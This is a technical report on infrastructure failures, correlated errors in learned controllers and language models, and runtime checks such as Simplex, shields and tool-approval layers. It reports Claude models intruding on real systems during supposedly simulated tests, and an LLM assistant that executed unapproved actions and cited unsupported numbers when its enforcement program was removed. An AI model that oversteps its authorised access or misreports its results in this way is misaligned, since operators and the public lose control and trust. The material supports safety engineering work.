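At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, radar feeds and radio links became unstable at 17 of the FAA's 22 en route centres. The FAA halted departures nationwide until 8:15 p.m., the longest such stop since September 2001. Halldale Group's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports that about 3,500 aircraft were in the air and all landed safely. Some radar feeds and frequencies kept working, so air traffic controllers could still track aircraft and talk to pilots. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stop. The stop disrupted 1.5 million passengers' journeys over three days, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026).

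The problem came from the telecommunications network, where about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds were overwhelming old equipment. Investigators found excess traffic at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where L3Harris had been installing a new router. The network recovered when the company blocked both sites.

The official explanation changed several times in under three weeks. On the first evening, officials pointed to ageing equipment (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). The next day, the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed a router that had failed during routine maintenance (Boggs, 2026, *What caused the FAA ground stop?*). On 30 November, L3Harris said two types of router were incompatible and a recent switch from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. Hewlett Packard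 Enterprise, which owns the manufacturer, had already said its device worked as configured.

Bedford, the FAA's head, told Congress on 1 December that technicians had tried and failed to install the router in October. On 13 November, he said, one of them forced the installation through without knowing that the main fibre line was faulty, which flooded a backup copper line with signals. The day after Bedford's account, Duffy told senators that L3Harris had misconfigured the router, creating a "loop of data", and that its technicians at the site were not equipped to monitor for problems, according to the Associated Press's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026).

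Duffy's account is the latest, and it is compatible with most of Bedford's because a faulty line, a wrong setting and poor monitoring could all have contributed. But each party has an interest in where the blame falls, and ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that Duffy's department asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris on the same day. Hanson (2026) describes a precedent in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. The inspector general traced a 2009 outage that delayed 820 flights to a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, which later merged with another company to form L3Harris.

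No AI was involved in the failure. SMART only gives advice, and both officials and its developer said it had no connection to the failure, according to *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026). It was an obvious possible cause because its nationwide expansion had begun only days earlier.

Routers copy broadcast messages, so a loop can turn a small fault into a flood of traffic. If each router forwards a message over two more lines, one message becomes 1,024 after ten steps, and in a loop the copies keep coming back. The FAA addressed this by disabling the broadcast function on about 60 similar routers. Limiting the traffic the network accepts from any one site would probably also have kept the flood local. The same kind of limit would suit language-model agents that call shared tools, because an agent that keeps repeating a failed request can also flood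 a network while every component is running.

### Driverless cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to traffic lights and about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the local power company's customers in the city. Fortune (2025) describes Waymo's driverless taxis stopping abruptly with their hazard lights on, some in the middle of junctions, so other drivers had to swerve around them.

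Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark signals. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. A car can send a request for remote staff to confirm that its choice is safe. So many cars sent requests at once that the staff could not keep up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

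Waymo hasn't said how many staff it had or how long the cars waited, but an invented example shows how quickly a queue can grow. Suppose 20 people each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day ten requests arrive each minute, and hardly any car waits. In a power cut, 60 a minute arrive and the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and a car that sends a new request waits seven and a half minutes before anyone starts on it. Traffic behind the waiting cars may then have to stop too.

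Staffing for a normal day relies on cars running into difficulty independently. The power cut was a common cause because it gave them all the same difficulty at once. Waymo's driving software is partly a learned controller, so AI was involved this time. According to the company, though, the software could handle a dark signal, and the bottleneck was the human check on its decisions.

San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the streets immediately, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*. Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. Service resumed a day later. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses driverless taxi services, said it was looking into the incident. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s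 San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports renewed calls for stricter regulation.

Waymo responded with a software update that gives its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively", in the company's words, quoted by Smart Cities Dive. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures. The update should reduce the number of requests, but it also removes some human checks, so the cars have to be right more often by themselves. They also now depend on outage data that could be late or wrong.

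Cities can install batteries for traffic signals on important routes. Korkali and colleagues had suggested this eight years earlier as a fairly cheap way to keep a power failure from becoming a traffic failure. It would also help to give the cars a time limit on each request and a safe default for when nobody answers, such as pulling over before the junction.

### What shared services would add

Grid companies, air navigation providers and city authorities are buying more and more services from outside suppliers, and some of these services could link systems that are otherwise mostly separate.

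Satellite timing is already such a link. Receivers in substations, mobile phone masts and some traffic signal cabinets get the time from navigation satellites. On a 60 Hz grid, a clock error of one millisecond shifts the measured angle of the voltage by 21.6 degrees. If the true angle between the two ends of a line is 10 degrees, a program using the faulty clock could calculate that the line is carrying three times its actual power. In a city, clocks that drift apart by half a minute turn a green wave into a series of red lights. Local clocks can keep time during a short loss of the satellite signal, but a false signal is more dangerous because the receivers may follow it without raising an alarm.

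A shared cloud or AI provider would create a similar link. Suppose a grid company, an air navigation provider and a city each use an AI adviser that is unavailable 1% of the time. If the three advisers fail independently, all three are down at once for about 32 seconds a year. If they run on one provider's computers and fail only when it does, all three are down at once for about 88 hours a year. Each organisation would record 99% availability in both cases, so none could detect the difference from its own records.

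A severe storm overloads lines, diverts flights and blocks streets, so all three advisers would send more requests in the same hour, as Waymo's cars did. The provider's data centres also depend on the grid, and a voltage disturbance like the one in Virginia could push them onto backup power. If the backup failed, grid operators would lose their adviser while they needed its help with the disturbance.

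These risks are manageable while AI only advises, because operators can work without it, though more slowly. They grow once organisations set staff numbers and operating margins on the assumption that the AI will always be available. A grid company that runs a model on its own premises doesn't depend on the provider's computers. A second provider also helps if it doesn't rent the same data centres. But two copies of the same software can still fail together, as the main and backup flight-plan systems did in Britain in 2023.

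### Restarting systems that need each other

After a large failure, two systems can deadlock, meaning that neither can start until the other is running. Grid operators need telephones and data links to coordinate a restart, and the telecommunications equipment needs electricity. Batteries can keep that equipment running at first, but if they last eight hours and the grid takes 15 to restore, roughly as long as Spain's did, operators lose their communications about halfway through.

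Korkali and colleagues note that communication failures reportedly hindered the restoration of Italy's grid after the blackout of September 2003. This made the blackout longer but not larger, whereas in Buldyrev's model the collapse spreads.

Longer loops are harder to notice. A telephone exchange may have a diesel generator, but the generator needs fuel, the pumps at the fuel depot need electricity, and the delivery truck has to get through streets where the traffic signals are out. Computer systems can have loops too. In October 2021, a faulty command cut Facebook's data centres off from the internet and disabled many of the internal tools that engineers would have used to fix the problem.

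Every loop of dependencies needs at least one member that can start without the others. For the grid, these are the plants that can start without outside power and the radios that have their own supply. A restoration planner that runs in a remote data centre cannot help restart the grid if the data centre, or the line to it, will not work until that grid's power returns. The planner would have to run on local equipment with its own power, and operators would need a plan they can follow without the planner.

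The order and speed of repairs also affect whether a cascade stops. *Recovery of Interdependent Networks* (Di Muro, La Rocca and colleagues, 2016) models crews making repairs while a cascade is still spreading. The crews repair failed nodes next to the part that still works, each with a given probability. If that probability is above a critical value, the cascade stops and both networks recover completely. Below it, they collapse. Grid operators follow a similar order when they extend a restored island outwards. In a cascade like the 15-round example, the best time to send crews would be during the slow middle rounds, even though the damage then seems to be levelling off.

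A written list of dependencies will probably miss some loops, because each company knows only its own part. A joint restart exercise can reveal more of them, but only if the participants go without their usual phones, internet access and cloud services for the day.

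## Errors in learned controllers and errors that many controllers share

In most of the failures described so far, each device did what its designers wanted. A learned controller can also be faulty on its own, because its developers trained it towards the wrong goal, on too narrow a range of conditions or in an inaccurate simulation. If a city installs a hundred copies of it, they all have the same fault.

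### Rewards that leave something out

Training improves a controller only at what its reward measures. Suppose a traffic signal controller earns one point for every car that crosses. The main road always has a queue, and each road has one lane that passes a car every two seconds when its light is green. Letting n cars out of the side street takes 2n seconds of green, plus two four-second phase changes during which no cars cross. In that time, n + 4 cars could have crossed from the main road. The controller loses four points whenever it serves the side street, however long the queue there, so its best policy is never to serve it.

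Penalising the longest wait helps, and so does squaring the queue lengths, as in max-pressure control. Penalising the total number of waiting cars doesn't help, because each car that leaves reduces the total by one, whichever street it was on.

The reward in RL2Grid, the grid benchmark, has a similar gap. Marchesini and colleagues reward the controller for each step the grid survives and for spare capacity on the lines, and penalize it for redispatch and energy losses, but not for switching. They note that experts disagree about how often grid companies can safely switch a component without wearing it out. Manufacturers typically test high-voltage breakers for 2,000 or 10,000 operations, so a controller that used the same breaker every hour could reach the lower figure in 12 weeks. The simulator limits how often a controller can act on the same line, but within that limit the controller gets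 no reward for sparing the equipment.

A reward can also include everything that matters but weigh it badly, which may be why Aziz and Wei's largest air-taxi network had the most near-collisions. Engineers are more likely to catch such faults if, separately from the reward, they measure outcomes such as the longest wait on any street or the number of times each breaker operates.

### Conditions outside training

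A controller may do much worse in conditions it wasn't trained for, as Aziz and Wei's air taxis did on random routes. A neural network produces an answer for any input, and the answer itself doesn't show whether training covered that kind of situation.

For example, a demand forecaster might train on data from winters no colder than −5 °C, when each degree of cold adds 100 MW of demand. Below −5 °C, many heat pumps switch on backup electric heaters, and each degree adds 250 MW. If the forecaster continues the old trend, its forecast for −10 °C will be 750 MW too low, on a day when the grid has little spare capacity.

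A program can catch this case by comparing the temperature with the range in the training data. New combinations of ordinary values are harder to catch. Each junction controller in the nine-junction grid described earlier receives 79 numbers. Even if each number could only be high or low, there would be about 6 × 10²³ combinations, far more than any training could cover.

In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, supercomputing and communication networks. They found that all four fields lacked safety guarantees for conditions that differ from those in training. They point to ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, which tells developers to define the conditions a system is built for, detect when it has left them and switch to a fallback. A grid company can easily write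 down a temperature range, but it would find it much harder to list every combination of line outages, solar output and demand in which it would still trust the controller.

### Simulators that differ from the real network

A controller can also learn a response that is correct in its simulator but wrong on the real network. Suppose that opening a valve by one notch adds 10 MW in the simulator, so the controller learns to fix a 50 MW shortage by opening the valve five notches. If a notch on the real plant adds 25 MW, the output rises by 125 MW and the shortage becomes a 75 MW surplus. The next correction turns that into a 112.5 MW shortage, and the error keeps growing by half at every step.

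Developers can reduce this risk by varying the simulator during training. If a notch adds from 5 to 25 MW depending on the version of the simulator, the controller might learn to move one notch per 15 MW of error, which shrinks the error by at least a third at each step in every version. This is slower than the original controller, which would have removed the whole error in one step if its simulator had been right.

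This works only for differences the developers thought to include, and even then it may not help much, as Al Rafi and colleagues found with delayed traffic signals. A controller trained on the Spanish grid company's assumption that power plants met their voltage obligations would have learned to rely on help that several plants didn't provide. Marchesini and colleagues consider more realistic grid simulators necessary before learned controllers can run real grids.

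Language-model agents can also misjudge whether their surroundings are real. Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be simulated. Anthropic assessed these incidents in September 2026 and concluded that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. Its earlier tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

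A digital twin combines live measurements with simulated switches, so an agent that has practised in one for months might treat a real command as another exercise and take risks it would otherwise avoid. A good record in the twin would not rule this out. Ordinary learned controllers don't have this problem, because they don't reason about whether their inputs are real. For agents, the grid company should use controls outside the model to determine which commands can reach real switches, rather than rely on the agent to tell real commands from exercises.

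### Why a second copy may add little

Engineers often protect a system with a backup. If a controller and its backup each fail once in every 1,000 times they are needed, and their failures are independent, both will fail once in every million times.

The beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers introduced in the 1970s, drops the assumption of independence. It says that a share β of each unit's failures has a cause that disables both units, while the rest affect each unit separately. If p is the probability that one unit fails, then

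P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1,

P(both fail) = 0.0001 + 0.0009² ≈ 0.0001

That is about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as with independent units.

| Shared part (β) | Two units both fail | Three units all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
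| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Once a tenth of the failures are shared, a third unit adds almost nothing. (The model assumes that a shared cause disables all three.)

The value of β depends on the kind of failure. If two computers run the same program, a broken power supply usually stops only one of them. A programming error stops both if they receive the same input, so β is close to 100% for such errors. The same is true of two copies of a learned controller.

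### The British flight-plan failure of 28 August 2023

The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes how one valid flight plan stopped both the main and backup computers that process flight plans for NATS in Britain. Both computers ran conventional software that followed written rules.

The flight was from Los Angeles to Paris. EUROCONTROL's computers added waypoints, the named points that mark a route, to the airline's plan and sent it to Britain. The NATS software then had to find where the aircraft would enter and leave British airspace. It found the entry point and looked for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected two candidates that did not. The next candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake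 in North Dakota.

The software now wrongly showed the flight leaving British airspace long before entering it. The main computer treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself, as its designers intended, to keep false information from reaching air traffic controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and also disconnected, all within about 20 seconds. The backup had its own room, power supply and data feed, which protected it against almost any failure except an error in the software that both computers ran.

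Staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, while the automatic system handled 800 in a busy hour. The plan that had stopped the computers stayed at the front of the queue and stopped them again each time engineers reconnected them. Automatic processing resumed after six hours. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million in total, but caused no reported safety incidents.

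NATS had asked for software that could handle duplicate names, but the supplier left out the necessary logic and the tests didn't reveal the omission. NATS found that the failure required six conditions at once. The software had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018, but that record was little evidence that it could handle this combination.

A backup with different software might have prevented the failure. A simpler remedy would have been to set aside the plan that had just stopped the main computer instead of passing it to the backup. The supplier agreed in hindsight. NATS argued that stopping was safest because the software couldn't determine whether one plan or many were faulty, but the Civil Aviation Authority's panel concluded that the system should have isolated the plan. The panel seems right, because the backup could have tried the next plan and stopped if that one failed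 too.

### Separately written programs

If copies share their errors, one possible remedy is to have different people write each version and let the versions vote. Nancy Leveson, who developed the idea of the process model, and John Knight tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

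Each program first had to pass 200 tests, and then ran on a million more. Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. The shared faults that the researchers examined always involved programs from both universities. In one such fault, several students forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line.

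People can make the same mistakes without copying because some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. Suppose programmers never fail on 99% of inputs but fail one time in ten on the other 1%. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000 overall. Two programs written separately both fail on

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one input in 10,000, the same result as a β of 10%.

The experiment drew criticism at the time for using students. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, reports that later experiments and theory supported its main finding, but that the launch program may be close to a worst case. Because of the program's logic, many internal errors don't show in the output, and when they do, they tend to show in different programs on the same inputs. In a NASA experiment, a vote among three programs failed on average a quarter as often as a single program. In a later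 flight-control experiment with better specifications and testing, such a vote failed about a thirteenth as often. Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting could be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it was useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Forty-eight programs, written in three languages with models from several companies, passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. A common mistake was to compute the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

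Having the programs vote in groups of three still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one program had failed 10,469 times, and without it the average for a single program would have been 173. Most of the gain therefore came from outvoting that program. The worst groups failed 419 times, because at least two of their members shared a fault.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

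Grid companies that use language models as advisers could ask two models and trust an answer when both give it. This protects against an error unless both models make it.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Replacing two older models with two more accurate ones may therefore reduce the number of errors but make a larger share of them hard to notice, because the two models agree.

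*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement in a legal test, where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

Results for code are somewhat better. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models attempt 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

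Choosing models from different companies may help less than choosing accurate ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If each accepts false claims with probability p, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

P(both accept) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

In a test of 15 models, simple classifiers read each model's internal activity to judge what it treated as true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models treated as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, that share rose slightly.

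In this equation, the rate of joint failures depends heavily on each model's accuracy. With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while halving p lowers it to 4.2%. At the much lower error rates that infrastructure requires, correlation accounts for nearly all joint failures. With p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, two models fail together about once in 10,000 cases, as in the beta-factor example. If their errors were independent, they would fail together about once in a million cases.

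These results come from exams, true-or-false claims and programming problems, so they don't measure β for models in a control room. But they do make agreement between models weaker evidence that an answer is right. For example, the models that agreed on the most dangerous line failures in the GridMind tests could have been right or could have made the same mistake. Comparing their answers with a full conventional calculation would have shown which.

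### The case for one shared model

Using a single model also lets developers concentrate all their testing on it and repair an error everywhere once they find it in one place. NATS installed filters soon after the 2023 failure and a permanent fix within 21 days. If it had used two different programs, engineers would have had to check whether the second had a similar fault.

Suppose a city has 1,000 junctions, and a fault in the signal controller appears at any one junction once in 1,000 months on average. If all the junctions run the same model, the fault will first appear somewhere in the city after about a month, and one update can fix it at every junction. If ten suppliers each run 100 junctions and each supplier's model has a comparable fault, each fault will take about ten months to appear, and engineers will have ten different faults to find.

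This argument works for faults that appear at one junction at a time, such as errors caused by an unusual lane layout. It fails when one event triggers the fault everywhere at once, because the city can't learn from the first failure in time to prevent the others. The update can also introduce a new error at every junction. Installing it at a few junctions first reduces that risk, but leaves the old fault in the others for longer.

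Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that statistical tests cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. A common target in aviation is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would require about three billion hours of operation without a failure, which is more than 340 years for 1,000 copies running at once. By the same calculation, 15 million successful flight plans could show only that the NATS software failed on fewer than one in five million plans.

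Butler and Finelli of NASA point out that experiments also can't show that separate programs fail independently at such low rates. A company that relies on two different models therefore can't justify a very low combined failure rate by multiplying their individual rates.

### What diversity costs

Writing several independent versions of a program used to cost several times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have greatly reduced the cost of writing code. But the owner still has to integrate, test and maintain every version. NATS said the main obstacle to using different software in its flight-plan backup was the cost of development, integration and safety assurance. It does use different software in its backups for radar and for radio communication with aircraft, where a failure would be more dangerous.

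Using people as a backup is also expensive. NATS estimated that entering 80% of the usual number of flight plans by hand would require about 200 additional staff and cost £10.75 million a year. Seven to nine years of extra staff would cost as much as the 2023 failure. NATS also expected more typing errors, and the panel agreed that the expense wasn't justified. But airlines and passengers bore most of the losses from the failure, so a provider that counts only its own costs will tend to buy too little protection.

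Two controllers can also disagree when both are right. In Bishop's example, two trains are approaching the same track, and a safe program could stop either one. If two programs choose different trains and the system combines their commands carelessly, it might stop both or neither. On a grid, disconnecting either of two lines might relieve an overload, while disconnecting both causes a blackout. The controllers therefore have to agree on a complete plan, which adds communication and leaves them less free to differ.

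Bishop suggests that protection based on a different principle may be more useful than another version of the same program, because all versions can follow the same wrong specification. Some nuclear plants, for example, have two computer systems that trigger separate shutdown mechanisms. The backup for a learned controller could be a simple written rule that uses different measurements, so that false data doesn't mislead both the controller and the rule. The backup would run the network less efficiently, but its owner could test it thoroughly and would not have to pay for a second learned controller.

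## Automatic limits and checks on a controller's actions

An action check is a program outside the controller that approves, changes or blocks each proposed action before a machine carries it out. It tests the action and its likely effect, not the controller's reasoning, so it also works with learned controllers that nobody fully understands.

### Simplex: handing over while recovery is still possible

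The Simplex design came from factory automation. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) described plants that kept outdated software because a bug in a new version could stop production. Having three computers vote doesn't solve this. If engineers upgrade one computer, the other two outvote it, and if they upgrade two, those two outvote the third even when the new version has a bug.

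Simplex runs an advanced controller alongside a simple one. The advanced controller performs better but hasn't been proved safe, while engineers have verified the simple one. A switch, also verified, decides which of them is in control. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), the design doesn't pair the advanced controller with a second copy of itself because copies share design faults.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a program that sorts lists. A fast, unproven program sorts the list, and a short check tests whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the program takes too long, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead. There is often no such quick way to tell whether a control command is the right one, so the Simplex switch applies a weaker test and allows any command after which the simple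 controller could still keep the system safe.

Engineers call a state recoverable if the simple controller can still keep the system within its limits from there. Suppose the voltage limit is 1.05 times the nominal value, the simple controller needs two seconds to take effect, and the voltage can rise by 0.004 each second until then. The simple controller can then recover only from 1.042 or below. A switch that checks once a second has to hand over control if it finds the voltage above 1.038, because the voltage could be above 1.042 by the next check.

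Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal controller runs complex software optimised for many conditions, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) tested the design on a simulated microgrid. A neural network regulated the voltage of a solar installation, with a droop controller as the backup. With only the solar panels connected, the network reached the target voltage in 68 milliseconds on average, compared with 102 for the droop controller. The researchers then replaced the network with a faulty controller that kept raising the voltage. The switch transferred control to the backup about three time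 steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have crossed the limit, so the safety margin took up very little of the usable voltage range.

The safety proof relies on a mathematical model of the microgrid. In that setting, the model's voltages differed from those of a detailed simulator by at most 0.08%, well below the 0.46% margin that remained at the handover. A real microgrid's voltages could differ more from the model's.

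Sometimes even the backup controller is too complex to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks during operation. Such a system checks a sequence of backup commands before it accepts a new action. If the check fails or runs out of time, the system follows the last sequence that passed. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks steered groups of simulated F-16 jets without collisions, even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

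### Shields

A shield blocks only the learned controller's unsafe actions. At a substation with 55 possible configurations, a shield could simulate all 55, rule out those that would overload a line and let the controller choose among the rest. It could also simulate only the controller's choice and replace it if it is unsafe, which takes less computing.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) takes the second approach. Its shield simulates the proposed action one step ahead. If any line would exceed its rating, the shield searches a short list of actions known to relieve overloads and picks the safe one that differs least from the proposal.

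In runs of up to 200 steps on a grid of 14 substations, the learned controller lasted 164 steps on average without the shield and 188 with it. A version that chose actions at random lasted only 102 steps with the shield, so a shield can't make up for a poor controller. One likely reason is that the shield checks only one step ahead and can therefore allow an action that is safe now but leaves no safe choice later.

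A shield has an advantage over putting the limits into the reward because it enforces them whatever the controller has learned, provided that the shield's simulation is right. In the RL2Grid tests, a controller trained with penalties for overloads went on to overload lines more severely.

### The control barrier condition

A shield that only checks whether the next state is within the limit allows a controller to approach that limit at full speed. A control barrier condition makes it slow down on the way. If h is the distance to the limit, each step must satisfy

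h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now)

with γ between 0 and 1. The controller may use up at most a share γ of the remaining distance in one step.

If the voltage is 1.04 and the limit is 1.05, h is 0.01. With γ = 0.5, h must be at least 0.005 after the next step, so the voltage may rise to 1.045 at most. In the following steps it may reach 1.0475 and then 1.04875, getting closer to 1.05 without crossing it. The condition also brings the voltage back toward the limit if it is already too high. At 1.054, h is −0.004, so the next value has to be 1.052 or lower.

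A filter based on this condition changes the command as little as possible. If the voltage is 1.04, each megavar of reactive power raises it by 0.001, and the controller tries to add eight megavars, the filter allows five.

γ also determines how large a model error the filter can tolerate. With γ = 0.5, a command may use half the remaining distance to the limit, so its real effect could be twice the predicted one without crossing the limit. With γ = 0.1, the effect could be ten times the predicted one, but the filter would let a command raise the voltage only to 1.041 in the next step.

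The condition protects the grid only if some available command satisfies it. If a nearby power plant disconnects and the voltage suddenly jumps by 0.02, no command can keep it below the limit. Filters can also chatter, meaning they rapidly start and stop intervening. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) gives chattering as one reason to prefer Simplex on small computers.

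### Why safe controllers can make an unsafe network

Suppose ten inverters are connected close together, each with a filter that applies the barrier condition correctly. All ten measure a voltage of 1.04 per unit, and each filter allows its inverter to raise the voltage by 0.005. Because each filter's calculation leaves out the other nine inverters, together the inverters raise the voltage by 0.05, to 1.09.

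One remedy, as with the overcorrecting controllers described earlier, is to give each inverter a smaller share. Limits on individual power lines have a similar gap, because every line can be within its rating even when losing one more line would bring down the network.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) uses contracts to close such gaps. Each component guarantees certain behaviour as long as the others keep their guarantees, and engineers prove that the guarantees together keep the system safe. For example, one area might guarantee to raise the voltage at a shared border by at most 0.002 per step and its neighbour by at most 0.003, so the voltage there would rise by at most 0.005 per step.

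Such a proof fails if someone breaks a contract, as several Spanish power plants did with their voltage obligations before the 2025 blackout. It also fails if equipment that affects the voltage, such as rooftop solar panels, has no contract at all.

The checks can also react together. If a hundred controllers have the same switch with the same threshold, one disturbance can make all of them hand over to their simple controllers at once. Engineers therefore have to test the simple controllers as a group too.

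### Proving what a neural network will do

Formal verification can prove that a neural network never produces a certain output for any input in a given range, including inputs that nobody has tested. Many networks consist of neurons called ReLUs, which output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Here is a network with two of them:

y = 2 · max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 3)

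There are only three cases for x between 0 and 4. Up to x = 1, both neurons are off and y is 0. From 1 to 3, only the first is on and y is 2x − 2, which is at most 4. From 3 to 4, both are on and y is x + 1, which is at most 5. This proves that y never exceeds 5 for any of the infinitely many values of x in this range.

The classic application is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its table of penalties took up about two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in a few megabytes. However, a network might give bad advice in situations where nobody had checked its output against the table.

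In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that could check these networks. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and 300 ReLUs that can each be on or off, giving about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Reluplex had to rule out most of these combinations in large groups, and some proofs still took many hours. It proved, for example, that one network never advises a turn when the other aircraft is far enough away. It also found inputs for which other desired properties did not hold.

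Newer tools routinely handle networks of this size. In an annual competition, some have proved properties of image classifiers with more than 100 million parameters, but only for tiny changes to a particular picture. Proving properties over a wide range of inputs is much harder. Proving that a whole control loop stays safe is also much harder, because the proof must include the physical system. Such proofs work best for small networks and systems with few variables.

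Damare and colleagues proved the safety of the droop controller rather than that of their neural network, which has about 199,000 parameters. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also assumes that a learned controller needs a monitor and a verified fallback.

A proof covers only the stated property and range of inputs, so live monitoring is needed to detect when the real system leaves that range. Al-Refai and colleagues surveyed four fields and found that researchers in all of them rarely combine formal verification with live monitoring. Proofs are even harder to apply to a language-model agent because they need an exact definition of a wrong answer, and nobody has one for every request an operator might type. Researchers working on grid agents mostly check the agent's actions instead.

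### Permitted tools and operator approval

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built an assistant for control rooms and tested it on a model of the Greek high-voltage grid. The language model can't run anything itself. It can only request a tool, and a separate program enforces four rules:

- The tool must be one of nine on a list.
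- The model gets at most five steps per request.
- An operator must approve any action with side effects.
- Every number in the results must come from a tool's output or the checked request.

An approval works once, for one exact action, and expires after five minutes. The 118 test tasks included attempts to get around the rules, such as false claims of authority. Across four models and 1,416 runs, the program enforced every rule each time it applied. When the researchers removed the program, the same model carried out all 45 actions that needed approval without getting it, and the tools' results supported the numbers in only 39% of its answers.

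The rules can't ensure that the model answers the right question. In 11 of 310 ordinary runs, it used the wrong data source or settings, such as reporting a solar forecast when the request was for wind. The numbers were genuine, so they passed. In three other runs, it proposed simulating the loss of one line when the request named two. An operator would have to notice such mistakes, but in these tests a program gave the approvals. The actions that needed approval only simulated line failures or started forecasts, and none operated a switch.

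### Testing each action in a digital twin

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a program that tests each proposed action in a digital twin of the grid. If the action would overload a line, cut off part of the network or disconnect too many customers, the program blocks it and alerts an operator.

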